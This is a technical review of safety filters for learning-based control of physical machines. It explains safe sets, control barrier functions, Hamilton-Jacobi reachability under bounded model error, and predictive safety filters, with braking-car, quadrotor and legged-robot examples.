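# Safety filters and reachability analysis with low-fidelity models for safe learning-based control

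## What a safety filter is and why its model is simple

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. At every control step, the filter checks whether the machine would still have a safe way to continue after carrying out the controller's proposed command, and replaces the command if it would not. A filter can work with any controller that lacks its own safety guarantee, including a human operator, but most of the recent interest is in filters for learned controllers, which choose commands using rules learned from data or by trial and error.

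A safety filter checks a command by using a model of the machine to predict what the command will do. The model is nearly always low-fidelity, meaning that it leaves out some variables or simplifies the physics, so its predictions are off by some amount, called the model error. The filter has to allow enough for this error to avoid approving a command that ends in a crash, but not so much that the machine can't do its job.

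Industry guidance already recommends a similar design. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, which recommends monitoring AI components continuously and keeping a backup system ready to take over.

### Why learned controllers break constraints

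A constraint is a condition that must hold at all times, such as staying on the track or below a maximum temperature. Reinforcement learning, the main source of the learned controllers discussed here, does not enforce constraints. The algorithm tries commands, records a reward for each outcome and shifts towards the commands that earned higher rewards. Early in training it has no data on which commands do harm, and it collects that data by issuing harmful commands.

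*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) illustrates this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. At each step, the learner picks a random command with some probability, because without random commands it might never find a better way to balance the pole. A safety filter between the learner and the cart kept the cart within a fixed stretch of track, and the learner reached high scores in fewer trials than without the filter.

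Turning off the random commands after training helps only partly. A learned controller's behaviour on a real machine depends heavily on how well its training data covered the situations it meets, and that data tends to miss rare, dangerous situations. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of filters for machines with many state variables, a controller without a filter stayed safe in only 21.53% of cases on one task.

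The usual remedy inside reinforcement learning is to charge a cost c for each violation and to require that the expected total stay within a budget d:

E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d

This limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can still far exceed the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a controller that runs 90 episodes at zero cost and 10 at a cost of 100. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one run in ten costs four times the budget. They then evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that budget. The worst tenth of episodes cost, on average, between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

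Most of those controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures mix two failures, a high average cost and a high cost in the worst episodes. The clearest example of the second failure alone is an algorithm named Constrained Policy Optimization. On one task its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a reward of 2.9 where three of the other algorithms scored about 25. High costs in the worst episodes are not inevitable, since Tetteh and Fleming brought the worst tenth within budget in simulated running tasks without losing the reward. But even a limit on the worst tenth permits individual violations.

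In theory, setting the budget to zero would be enough, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in practically every run. But the algorithm has to estimate the average from violations that have already happened. Many of these methods multiply the cost by a penalty weight and raise the weight when the cost is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller may break constraints while the weight is still adapting, and that readers should not confuse such methods with a hard safety filter.

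### The safe set and the ideal filter

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that suffices to predict what it does next: for a car on a straight road, its position and speed. The input u is whatever the controller can set at each step, such as braking force or motor torque, within the limits U of the hardware. A model is a function f that takes the current state and input and returns the next state:

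x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

A system can satisfy its constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that puts the main methods into one framework, gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Similarly, a car that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second is still on the track but may already be unable to stay there.

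The filter therefore works with a smaller set of states, called a safe set S. Every state in S satisfies the constraints and has at least one permitted input that keeps the next state in S, so a machine that starts in S can stay there indefinitely. A backup policy is a controller whose only task is to choose inputs that keep the machine in S.

Finding a large safe set is hard, though finding some safe set is usually easy. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot standing still away from obstacles already has one, with a backup policy of never moving. The largest possible safe set contains every state from which some controller could keep the constraints satisfied. A filter is conservative to the extent that it forbids states or inputs that are in fact safe.

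With a safe set in hand, the ideal filter is easy to write down. Let u_L be the input that the learned controller proposes. The filter applies

u = the v in U that minimises ‖v − u_L‖, subject to f(x, v) ∈ S

The filter applies the permitted input closest to the proposed input u_L that keeps the next state in the safe set S. If u_L keeps the next state in S, the filter applies it unchanged. The definition of S ensures that there is always at least one permitted input that does so. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) states the filter in much this form.

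A more ambitious version would minimise the total change over all future time. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues start from that version and explain that it cannot be run as written because the filter receives the proposed inputs one at a time, without access to later ones. Most of this work also makes the simplifying assumption that sensors report the state exactly.

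The filter's definition does not mention the task, and Hsu and colleagues use this to formally separate safety from performance. If the filter uses the largest safe set, the best result a learner can reach on the filtered machine while ignoring safety equals the best result any safe controller could reach on the original machine. This is because the filter blocks only inputs that could take the machine out of the largest safe set, and no safe controller would use those inputs.

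Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, had already put the idea to practical use by treating the filter and the machine together as a new "safe system" on which any reinforcement learning algorithm can run unmodified. Engineers can then retrain the learned controller, or give it a different task, without redoing the safety argument. They can't do this with a controller trained under a cost limit, because any safety it has is specific to that controller and often to that task.

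*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports the separation by showing that a learner can still attain the best long-run performance under a sufficiently permissive filter. That condition matters because the filters engineers can compute use smaller safe sets, and the best safe behaviour may lie partly outside them.

### Switching, adjusting and planning

The simplest real filter passes the proposed input while the machine is well inside the safe set and switches to the backup policy at the boundary, without searching for the closest safe input. This keeps the machine safe but can make it jerk, because the backup policy pushes the state back inside and the learned controller then drives it out to the boundary again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering.

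Wabersich and colleagues test a switching filter on a simulated pendulum that has to stay within 0.3 radians of upright while the proposed torque swings between full left and full right. The filter kept the pendulum within the limit, but the torque jumped back and forth near the boundary. Running the backup policy for longer each time would reduce this chattering, but it would also take control away from the learned controller for longer.

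A control barrier function gives a smoother alternative. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large, so the condition allows a fast approach to the boundary. The allowed rate shrinks near the boundary, and at the boundary, where h = 0, h may not fall at all. For h to qualify, every state in the set must have some permitted input that satisfies the condition. Among the inputs that satisfy it, the filter applies the one closest to the proposed input. For many machines, finding that input is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly at every step.

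Smoothness can matter for the task as well as the hardware. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested a smooth filter in simulation and on a real robot that uses camera images to handle objects. The filter doubled the task completion rate compared with earlier switching filters.

Both designs need a usable safe set before the machine starts. Model predictive control (MPC) does much of that work at run time. An MPC controller uses the model to plan a sequence of inputs some steps ahead, subject to the constraints. It applies only the first input, measures the new state and plans again. A predictive safety filter plans the same way, looking for a plan that starts with the proposed input and ends in a state known to be safe.

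### A car in front of an obstacle

A braking car shows all of this in numbers. The car approaches an obstacle at speed v and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Under constant braking it needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop, so at 10 m/s it needs 10 m. Its largest safe set is therefore every combination of distance s and speed v with

s ≥ v²/(2·5)

The backup policy is full braking. Suppose the learned controller has failed to register the obstacle and proposes to coast at 10 m/s. A switching filter does nothing until the car is 10 m away and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². (A filter that checks ten times a second has to act up to a metre earlier, because the car covers a metre between checks.)

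For a barrier filter, take h = s − v²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop, and α(h) = 2h. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the rate of acceleration a, so dh/dt = −v − va/5. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ −5 + 10h/v

At 10 m/s this reduces to a ≤ s − 15. At 15 m the car may no longer speed up. If it is still going 10 m/s at 12 m, it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it must brake fully, as it would with the switching filter. So the barrier filter starts earlier than the switching filter and brakes more gently.

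Hess and colleagues simulated a car with the same braking limit, starting 8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. The switching filter braked as hard as possible when the car reached the boundary of the safe set, which at that speed is 3.6 m from the obstacle. Both filters prevented a collision, but the barrier filter intervened sooner and slowed the car more smoothly.

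That result depends on the car braking at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the tyres deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The switching filter still lets it coast until it is 10 m from the obstacle, so the car reaches the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The filter's arithmetic is correct, but its model doesn't account for wet roads.

### Why the model stays simple

A wet road is easy to add to a braking model, but most differences between a machine and its model are harder to include. An engineer may describe a quadrotor as a point mass, with a position and velocity but no tilt or rotor delay. A linear model of a submarine is accurate near one speed and attitude and becomes less accurate away from them. A racing car's model may use a reasonable formula for tyre grip with coefficients that nobody has tuned to the car's tyres. All three are low-fidelity models, and each can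 be good enough to control the machine most of the time.

One reason to use a simple model is to save time. Wabersich and colleagues count deriving, identifying and verifying high-fidelity models among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller.

The stronger reason is that most safety computations become impractical on detailed models. The standard way to compute the largest safe set, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, stores a value at every point of a grid over the states. With 100 grid points per variable, the car above needs 10,000 values. A point mass in three dimensions has six variables and needs a trillion values, and a quadrotor with tilt and rotation rates has twelve variables and needs 10²⁴. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

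The other methods run into trouble in their own ways:

- Nobody has a general recipe for constructing a control barrier function for a complicated nonlinear machine. One common technique requires equations made of polynomials.
- An MPC planner with a nonlinear model has to solve a hard optimisation problem within each control cycle, and may not finish in time.
- The most detailed models are often simulators that output the next state without exposing usable equations, and many proof techniques need the equations.

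Engineers can instead keep the simple model and estimate its error from data, usually with a Gaussian process. This regression method returns a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty, which is typically small near the data and larger far from them. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, fit one to the difference between the simple model's predictions and the machine's actual behavior. They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on remote-controlled race cars that needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. The uncertainty estimate also depends on assumptions, though. Schoellig and colleagues show a Gaussian process with badly chosen settings whose predictions are wrong and whose uncertainty estimates are too small.

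So every filter needs some statement about the part of the machine that its model leaves out. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write one down in a form that covers much of the field. Let μ(x, u) be the simple model's prediction. The true next state, apart from random noise, differs from it by at most some amount e(x, u):

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ e(x, u)

The right-hand side is an error bound, and a guarantee derived from it holds only where the bound holds. *ConDR* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated chase in which a filter protects an evader from a pursuer. The experimenters made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the filter's model. The collision rate held steady until the mismatch roughly equalled the filter's safety margin, and then rose.

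How to account for the missing part of the machine is the question that divides the field. There are six main answers:

- Assume a bound on the error and compute a safe set in advance that withstands the worst error within it.
- Search for a backup plan at every control step, and plan against limits stricter than the real ones so that the error has room.
- Learn the error from data, usually with a Gaussian process, and plan with the corrected model and its remaining uncertainty.
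- Learn a backup policy that stays safe under the worst model still consistent with the data, and hand control to it before the predicted cost exceeds the budget. Wendl and colleagues take this route.
- Prove safety on a reduced model and compute how far the full machine can stray from the reduced model's path.
- Train the filter itself in a detailed simulator. This reaches machines far too complex for a grid, but it weakens the promise: Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe the guarantee of their own learned filter as soft rather than hard.

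## Computing a safe set in advance from a bounded model error

The only fact about the model error that worst-case reachability requires is its maximum size. An engineer may be unable to predict how wind, worn parts and a flexing frame will affect a machine from moment to moment, but still be confident that together they never change its acceleration by more than 1.5 m/s². The method assumes that the error can take any value within that limit at any moment, including the most harmful one. Before the machine moves, a computer finds the states from which the controller can keep it safe against every such error.

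The control theorist Claire Tomlin and her collaborators turned this into a filter for learned controllers. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, applied such a filter to a reinforcement learning algorithm. In one test, a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved, and the safety analysis assumed only limits on the vehicle's motion.

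The case for this approach is strong. A controller that can withstand the worst model error within the bound can withstand any other error within it, so the guarantee doesn't require probabilities or an explanation of the error's source. The method also aims to find the largest set of states for which such a guarantee is possible. If that set is too small to be useful, the cause is the bound. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the method accepts general nonlinear equations and safe sets of any shape, while many faster methods need linear or polynomial equations. Nearly all the computation happens before the machine starts, because at run time the filter only looks up values in a table.

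### Safety as a game

In continuous time, the model f gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

The extra input d is the disturbance, which stands for everything the model omits. It can take any value in the error bound D(x), a set that may vary with the state x.

Let l(x) be the margin by which a state satisfies the constraints, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative once the machine has violated them. One collision is enough to ruin a run, so the outcome of a run is the smallest margin at any time. The controller plays to make that smallest margin large, and the disturbance plays to make it small. The outcome under best play on both sides is the safety function:

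V(x) = min over d, max over u, of the smallest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

The disturbance has a slight advantage in this game because at every instant it may depend on the input the controller has just picked, though not on later inputs. Bansal and colleagues explain that the rule is there because, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will turn out to be the worst one for it, not because anyone expects a real disturbance to react to the controller.

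The safe set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. From any of these states, the controller can keep the constraints satisfied forever under any disturbance within the bound. If V(x) is negative, some disturbance within the bound forces a violation.

No computer can try out every pair of strategies, so the standard method works backwards from the end of a game of fixed length T. At the end no time remains, and V(x, T) = l(x). At earlier times V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

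min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

Neither term in the braces may be negative, and at least one must be zero. The condition l − V ≥ 0 means that the worst margin over the rest of the game can't be better than the current margin.

In the other term, ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. The controller chooses u to make this rate as large as possible, assuming that d then takes the value that makes it smallest. Adding ∂V/∂t accounts for the decreasing time left. If the worst moment still lies ahead, V is below l and the whole term must be zero, because V stays constant along the trajectory under the best u and the worst d. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the term may be positive, because the margin only improves from here.

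The computer stores V at the points of a grid and steps backwards in time. If a safe set exists, V settles down inside it as T grows, and the filter can use a single table that no longer depends on time. Its rule is

u = u_L if V(x) > 0, and otherwise the u that maximises min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)

This switching filter uses a safe set that allows for model error. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls the rule least restrictive because the learned controller may apply any input while V is positive. At the boundary, the input closest to u_L that stops V from falling would be enough. The filter instead applies the safest input, which raises V the most, in case the model is worse than expected.

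### What a bound costs the braking car

Take again the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², and suppose that wet roads and worn brakes can take away up to m of that. With the distance s to the obstacle as the margin, the safety function is the distance left over after an emergency stop on the worst permitted road:

V(s, v) = s − v²/(2(5 − m))

This solves the inequality. If the car brakes at b and loses d of that braking, V falls at rate v because the car gets closer, and rises at rate v(b − d)/(5 − m) because it slows down. The controller's best choice is b = 5 and the worst disturbance is d = m, so the two rates cancel and the second term is zero.

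At 10 m/s, a possible loss of 1 m/s² of deceleration raises the required distance from 10 m to 12.5 m, and a possible loss of 3 m/s² raises it to 25 m. A possible loss of 4.5 m/s² raises it to 100 m, and with a possible loss of 5 m/s², the car is safe only if it is already stopped.

A filter with an error bound of 1 m/s² stops the car in time on a wet road where the tyres deliver 4 m/s², because the bound covers that deceleration. On a dry road, the same filter prevents the car from coasting at 10 m/s between 12.5 m and 10 m from the obstacle, although the car could still stop. With a bound of 3 m/s², this restriction begins at 25 m.

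On a dry road the switching rule also makes the car chatter, because full braking slows it faster than the filter assumed and pushes V back above zero. If the learned controller coasts whenever it has control, the filter brakes about four fifths of the time, so the car slows at 4 m/s² on average, just as it would on a wet road.

### Learning the bound from flight data

The bound on model error must be wide enough to cover the true error, but a wide bound can make the safe set very small. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, proposed measuring the disturbance during operation and periodically recomputing the safe set. They used this method to learn an altitude controller on a real quadrotor. The learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one, and the quadrotor stayed safe while learning.

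Two years later, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, estimated the disturbance with a Gaussian process. They also checked the estimate against measured disturbances. If one came too close to the bound, the filter shrank the region where the learned controller could act freely.

Fisac and colleagues developed this into the fullest version of the approach. At each state the machine visits, the filter subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured one, and the remainder is a measurement of d. A Gaussian process fitted to these remainders gives a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and the bound is

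D(x) = [d̄(x) − zσ(x), d̄(x) + zσ(x)]

The factor z sets the probability p that the interval contains the true disturbance. Fisac and colleagues set p to 95%, which makes z about 1.96. The computer then solves the game again with the new bound. As data come in, the bound can tighten and the safe set can grow.

But the 95% applies to each state separately. The boundary of a safe set contains infinitely many states, and the chance that the interval is right at all of them is lower. Earlier guarantees typically relied on an even stronger assumption, that the bound was correct throughout the constraint set.

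Fisac and colleagues prove that, for any number α ≥ 0, a machine that starts with V ≥ α stays in that region under the safe policy if the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state where V = α. The bound can be false everywhere else. The state moves continuously, so it can't leave the region without crossing the surface V = α. On that surface, the safe policy keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance within the bound, including the true one.

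In the car example, V = 5 in the states from which the car would stop 5 m short of the obstacle on the worst road the bound allows. If ice that the bound doesn't allow for covers the last 5 m, a filter that brakes only at V = 0 will fail, but one that brakes at V = 5 will stop the car before it reaches the ice.

The theorem doesn't identify a value of α that works. Fisac and colleagues handle this with a check that runs during operation. As measurements arrive, the filter updates the Gaussian process and computes λ(x), the current probability that the true disturbance at the machine's state lies inside the bound behind the safe set. Right after each new safe set, λ equals p everywhere. Measurements that disagree with the earlier estimate pull λ down. Once it drops to a threshold λ₀, the safe policy takes over, even if V is well above zero:

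u = u_L if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, and otherwise the safest input

The check is fast enough to run in flight, while computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes. But it gives only a local guarantee that, with probability at least λ, the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check, which computes the probability that the bound holds across at least one entire level set between zero and the current V. Their numerical methods could evaluate that probability at only about 25 sample points, too few to be much use, so the flights relied on the local check.

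### A quadrotor, a point mass and a fan

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors with a very crude model. An on-board controller kept the vehicle stable sideways, and the filter handled only vertical flight. Its model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the acceleration was the sum of thrust, gravity and d. The team found the thrust coefficients by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m, and a motion-capture system measured its state. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm learned the controller by adjusting feedback gains during the flight.

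In the first experiment, the learner started in mid-air with all its gains at zero and had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and did not learn a better one or run the check. The quadrotor immediately went into free fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to hover just above the floor. It chattered there for a while as control switched back and forth between the learner and the filter. These interruptions slowed learning, because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands from data recorded under the safe policy. The quadrotor never crashed. The learner got it to climb at about 40 seconds, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target.

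The second experiment tested learning the bound, starting again from ±1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds of flight, the system fitted a Gaussian process and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because the early data had produced a bound that was too tight. Measured disturbances kept coming close to the edge of the bound, so the check activated the safe policy several times to keep the quadrotor away from the ground. A third safe set, computed from 20 seconds of data, fell between the first two in size. The learner then resumed following its target, and the check triggered no further interventions.

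For the third experiment, the team switched to a lighter quadrotor that wind affects more, and set the bound at ±2 m/s², which was ample for normal flight. About 45 seconds in, they turned on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The vehicle had to use thrust to hold its position, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the filter detected the discrepancy near the floor and kept the vehicle out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

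This is good evidence that a two-variable model can protect a real aircraft, although it comes from a few indoor flights. The fan also suited the check because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the vehicle could measure the disturbance before it was in serious danger. A sudden gust close to the floor would have left the filter far less time to respond.

### More than two variables

The choice of vertical flight also kept the computation small. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) estimate that each grid point takes about a millisecond in total. At that rate, a grid with 100 points per axis takes 10 seconds in two dimensions and more than 30 years in six. They wanted a safe set for a quadcopter with ten state variables, for which even a grid with 50 points per axis has nearly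 10¹⁷ points and would take about three million years.

The main reply to this problem is decomposition, which means splitting the machine into parts and solving a smaller game for each. Near hover, the quadcopter splits into three:

- Motion along one horizontal axis has four variables: position, speed, tilt and a tilt rate.
- Motion along the other horizontal axis has the same four.
- Vertical motion has two, altitude and speed.

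The equations for the model's three parts share no variables, inputs or wind, so the quadcopter is safe exactly when all three parts are. Splitting the model this way shrinks the grids to about 5.8 million points for each horizontal part and 10,000 for the vertical one.

Recomputing the safe set for a new wind estimate took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop, which is too slow to use in flight. Herbert and colleagues cut this to 22 minutes by starting the computation from the previous V instead of from l, and to about 2 minutes by first solving the problem on a coarse grid. In a full simulation, where the computer was also running other tasks, an update took 3.3 minutes on average. When wind appeared in one corner of the simulated room, the quadcopter retreated to a smaller level set of its old V and stayed there until the new safe set was ready. Herbert and colleagues did not test this on hardware.

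Few machines split this neatly, but *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), the work behind this technique, also covers parts that share some variables or inputs. It shows that for such systems a disturbance makes the set rebuilt from the parts approximate, but conservative. For machines that don't split at all, Bansal and colleagues describe a rougher method that cuts a connection between two parts and treats the variable that passed through it as another disturbance. The guarantee still holds, but the filter also has to account for values of that variable that would never occur together with the rest of the state.

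The quadcopter model splits into independent parts only because it assumes small tilt angles and ignores rotation about the vertical axis. In a steep turn the parts affect each other, so the bound on model error has to cover that effect as well as the wind. Some of the speed gained by decomposition therefore comes from using a cruder model.

### Uncertain parameters and abrupt changes

A Gaussian process of the kind Fisac and colleagues used provides little information about the model error far from its data. But engineers often know the form of the equations from physics, and only a few numbers, such as mass or thrust, are uncertain. Braking data from one stretch of road can then narrow the error bound at speeds outside the data.

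Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, build this knowledge into the game. They write the model as

f(x, u) = Θᵀφ(x, u)

where φ is a known list of functions and Θ holds the unknown coefficients. They start from a Gaussian guess about Θ and update it with noisy measurements of how fast the state changes. The model enters the variational inequality only through max_u ∇V · f, which is called the Hamiltonian. For each input u, the updated guess gives ∇V · f a mean and a standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues replace the Hamiltonian with

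max_u [ mean − β × standard deviation ]

They choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this is no larger than the true Hamiltonian for all states and all ∇V simultaneously. With the same probability, the resulting V is no higher than the true value, and the computed safe set lies inside the true one. This improves on the 95% in Fisac and colleagues' work because a single probability covers the whole safe set. However, it requires the form of the equations to be right, and the model has no separate disturbance for wind or anything else the equations leave out, so its assumptions are stronger.

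Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables. A single run with 20 samples was enough to produce safe sets that lay inside the true ones. When they used the mean without the standard deviation, the computed sets included unsafe states.

They also simulated a lunar lander with six variables, using 100 samples. A grid was infeasible, so they approximated V with a neural network, which gives up the formal guarantee. Of 1,000 runs from states the network labelled safe, 981 stayed within the constraints. The network probably caused most of the 19 failures, since a second network trained on the true equations did worse, with 946 runs staying within the constraints. The test was fairly easy, however, because the initial guess about thrust was centred on the true values.

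Legged robots pose a different problem, because their equations change abruptly when a foot leaves the ground. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, compute a separate V for each mode of movement, such as standing or flying through the air, and account for possible switches to other modes in each V. When the controller proposes a switch, their filter allows it if V would still be at least zero afterwards, and otherwise makes the safest switch available. The filter then applies the usual rule to the continuous input. Borquez and colleagues prove that this keeps the machine in the safe set under any controller. In one simulation, the controller only pushed a jumping robot sideways into obstacles, and the filter made the robot jump over them. Extra modes are fairly manageable because computation grows with the square of their number, but it still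 grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

Their hardware tests show how much model error a bound can cover. They modeled a walking robot with twelve joints using four continuous variables: two position coordinates, heading and forward speed. A disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s in the robot's velocity had to account for everything the model left out, including errors by the controller that moved the legs. The computation took about 7 hours, after which each lookup took about a millisecond. They used V in a planner that also steers the robot to a goal, rather than in a filter. The robot walked an obstacle course ten times with each of two leg controllers, while people pushed it or held it back. It reached the goal every time without a collision.

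In simulation, Borquez and colleagues tested the same planner closer to its limit by adding a disturbance of 0.4 m/s. With this disturbance, 81% of the runs that reached the goal were free of collisions, compared with 48% for an MPC planner that used the same four-variable model. They attribute the collisions partly to the leg controller's errors, which together with the added disturbance could exceed 0.5 m/s. In these collisions, the robot overlapped the obstacles by about 5 cm on average, less than the 10 cm grid spacing.

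## Searching for a backup plan at every step

A filter that looks up a precomputed safe set needs an answer ready for every state the machine could be in. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the predictive safety filter, which avoids computing a large safe set beforehand by searching at each control step for a safe plan from the machine's current state. It picks the plan whose first input is closest to the proposed input. The filter's safe set is the set of states from which this search succeeds.

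The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. A full grid was impractical for Herbert and colleagues' ten-variable quadcopter, but a 20-step plan for a machine with ten state variables and three inputs consists of only 260 numbers, and an eleventh state variable adds only 20. However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and its guarantee holds only while that problem has a solution.

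Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed this approach for linear models with an added disturbance in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. Their *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* then extended it to nonlinear models learned from data, and *Automatica* published a revised version of that paper in 2021 as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. A related scheme, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, also guarantees with high probability a way back to a safe region at every step, but it is itself an MPC controller rather than a filter for another controller.

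### The optimisation problem

Let z₀, …, z_N be the planned states and v₀, …, v_{N−1} the planned inputs. The number of steps N is called the horizon. At step k the filter solves

minimise ‖v₀ − u_L‖

subject to, for i = 0, …, N − 1,

z₀ = x(k), z_{i+1} = μ(z_i, v_i)

z_i ∈ X_i, v_i ∈ U_i

E(z_i, v_i) ⊆ E_i

z_N ∈ T_N

and applies v₀ to the machine.

As in the ideal filter, the aim is to apply an input as close as possible to the proposed one. Only the first planned input counts toward this aim, so a plan that ends in an emergency stop is as good as a gentler plan with the same first input. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this generally makes the filter's problem easier than the learned controller's, since a backup plan has to be safe but need not be comfortable or economical.

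The plan starts at the measured state and follows the simple model μ as if it were exact. The sets X_i and U_i are the limits on states and inputs. At i = 0 they are the real limits, and they become stricter at later steps to leave room for model error.

The error bound E(z, v) is the set of model errors that are plausible, given the data, at a planned state z and input v. The filter requires this set to fit inside an allowed set E_i, which keeps the plan out of regions far from the data. Without this condition, the filter would have to allow for the largest possible error at every state and input. The condition also means that engineers don't have to map the region where the model is good, which would change with every new batch of data.

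T is the terminal safe set, and T_N is a slightly smaller version of it. From any state in T, a known backup policy must keep the constraints satisfied from then on. T can be quite small, and engineers can often find a suitable set near a steady state. In a simulated pendulum test, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose T as the set of states in which the pendulum hangs within 30 degrees of straight down and turns at no more than 30 degrees per second. The backup policy was to apply no torque.

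The machine doesn't have to stay in T. A pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees leaves T because it swings through the bottom at well over 30 degrees per second, but it never comes near its real limits.

For the braking car, T can be the states in which the car stands still in front of the obstacle. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, the filter runs ten times a second and each plan has 30 steps. At 11 m from the obstacle, the filter still lets the car coast, because it can coast for 1 m and then stop in the remaining 10 m. At 10.5 m, coasting for a full step would leave too little distance to stop. The smallest change that still lets the car stop in time is to brake at about 2.5 m/s² for one step and fully after that. The filter finds these decisions without using the stopping-distance formula, which would lead to the same ones.

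The horizon has to be long enough for the backup plan to reach the terminal set. Full braking from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, so a filter with a horizon of 15 steps can't find any plan that ends at a standstill. It therefore can't approve any input at that speed, even on an empty road. The engineer then has to lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing, or find a larger terminal set.

### Shortening the plan

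Because the machine may leave T, finding a full-length plan at one step doesn't ensure that there is one at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm deals with this by counting the steps j since it last found a full-length plan:

- If there is a plan of N steps, apply its first input and reset j to zero.
- If there isn't, and j is less than N, search for a plan of N − j steps and apply its first input.
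- If j has reached N, the machine is in T, so apply the backup policy that belongs to T.

The shortened search still minimises the distance to u_L, so the learned controller keeps some influence while the machine heads for T.

With a perfect model, which needs no tightening, this always works if a plan exists at the start. Suppose the filter finds a plan v₀, …, v_{N−1} and applies v₀. The machine is now exactly at z₁. The remaining inputs v₁, …, v_{N−1} take it through z₂, …, z_N, which all satisfy the constraints because the filter checked them when it made the plan. These inputs are therefore a valid plan of N − 1 steps. If the filter finds no full-length plan at the next step either, a valid plan of N − 2 steps remains, and so on until the machine reaches T.

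The tail is also useful in practice, because solvers for nonlinear problems sometimes run out of time or miss a solution that exists. When that happens, a machine with a perfect model could carry out the next input of the stored plan.

### Planning against stricter limits

A real machine doesn't arrive exactly at z₁, so the old tail may now run slightly outside the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this with constraint tightening. Scale every constraint so that its limit is 1. The limit for step i of the plan is then 1 − ε_i, where

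ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

The number ε is the margin for the first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the machine returns to a planned path after an error. A suitable feedback controller must be able to multiply the machine's distance from the path by about √ρ or less at every step. If the machine can get back in a single step, ρ is close to 0 and the margin stays at ε. If it returns slowly, ρ is close to 1 and the margin grows by nearly ε with each step.

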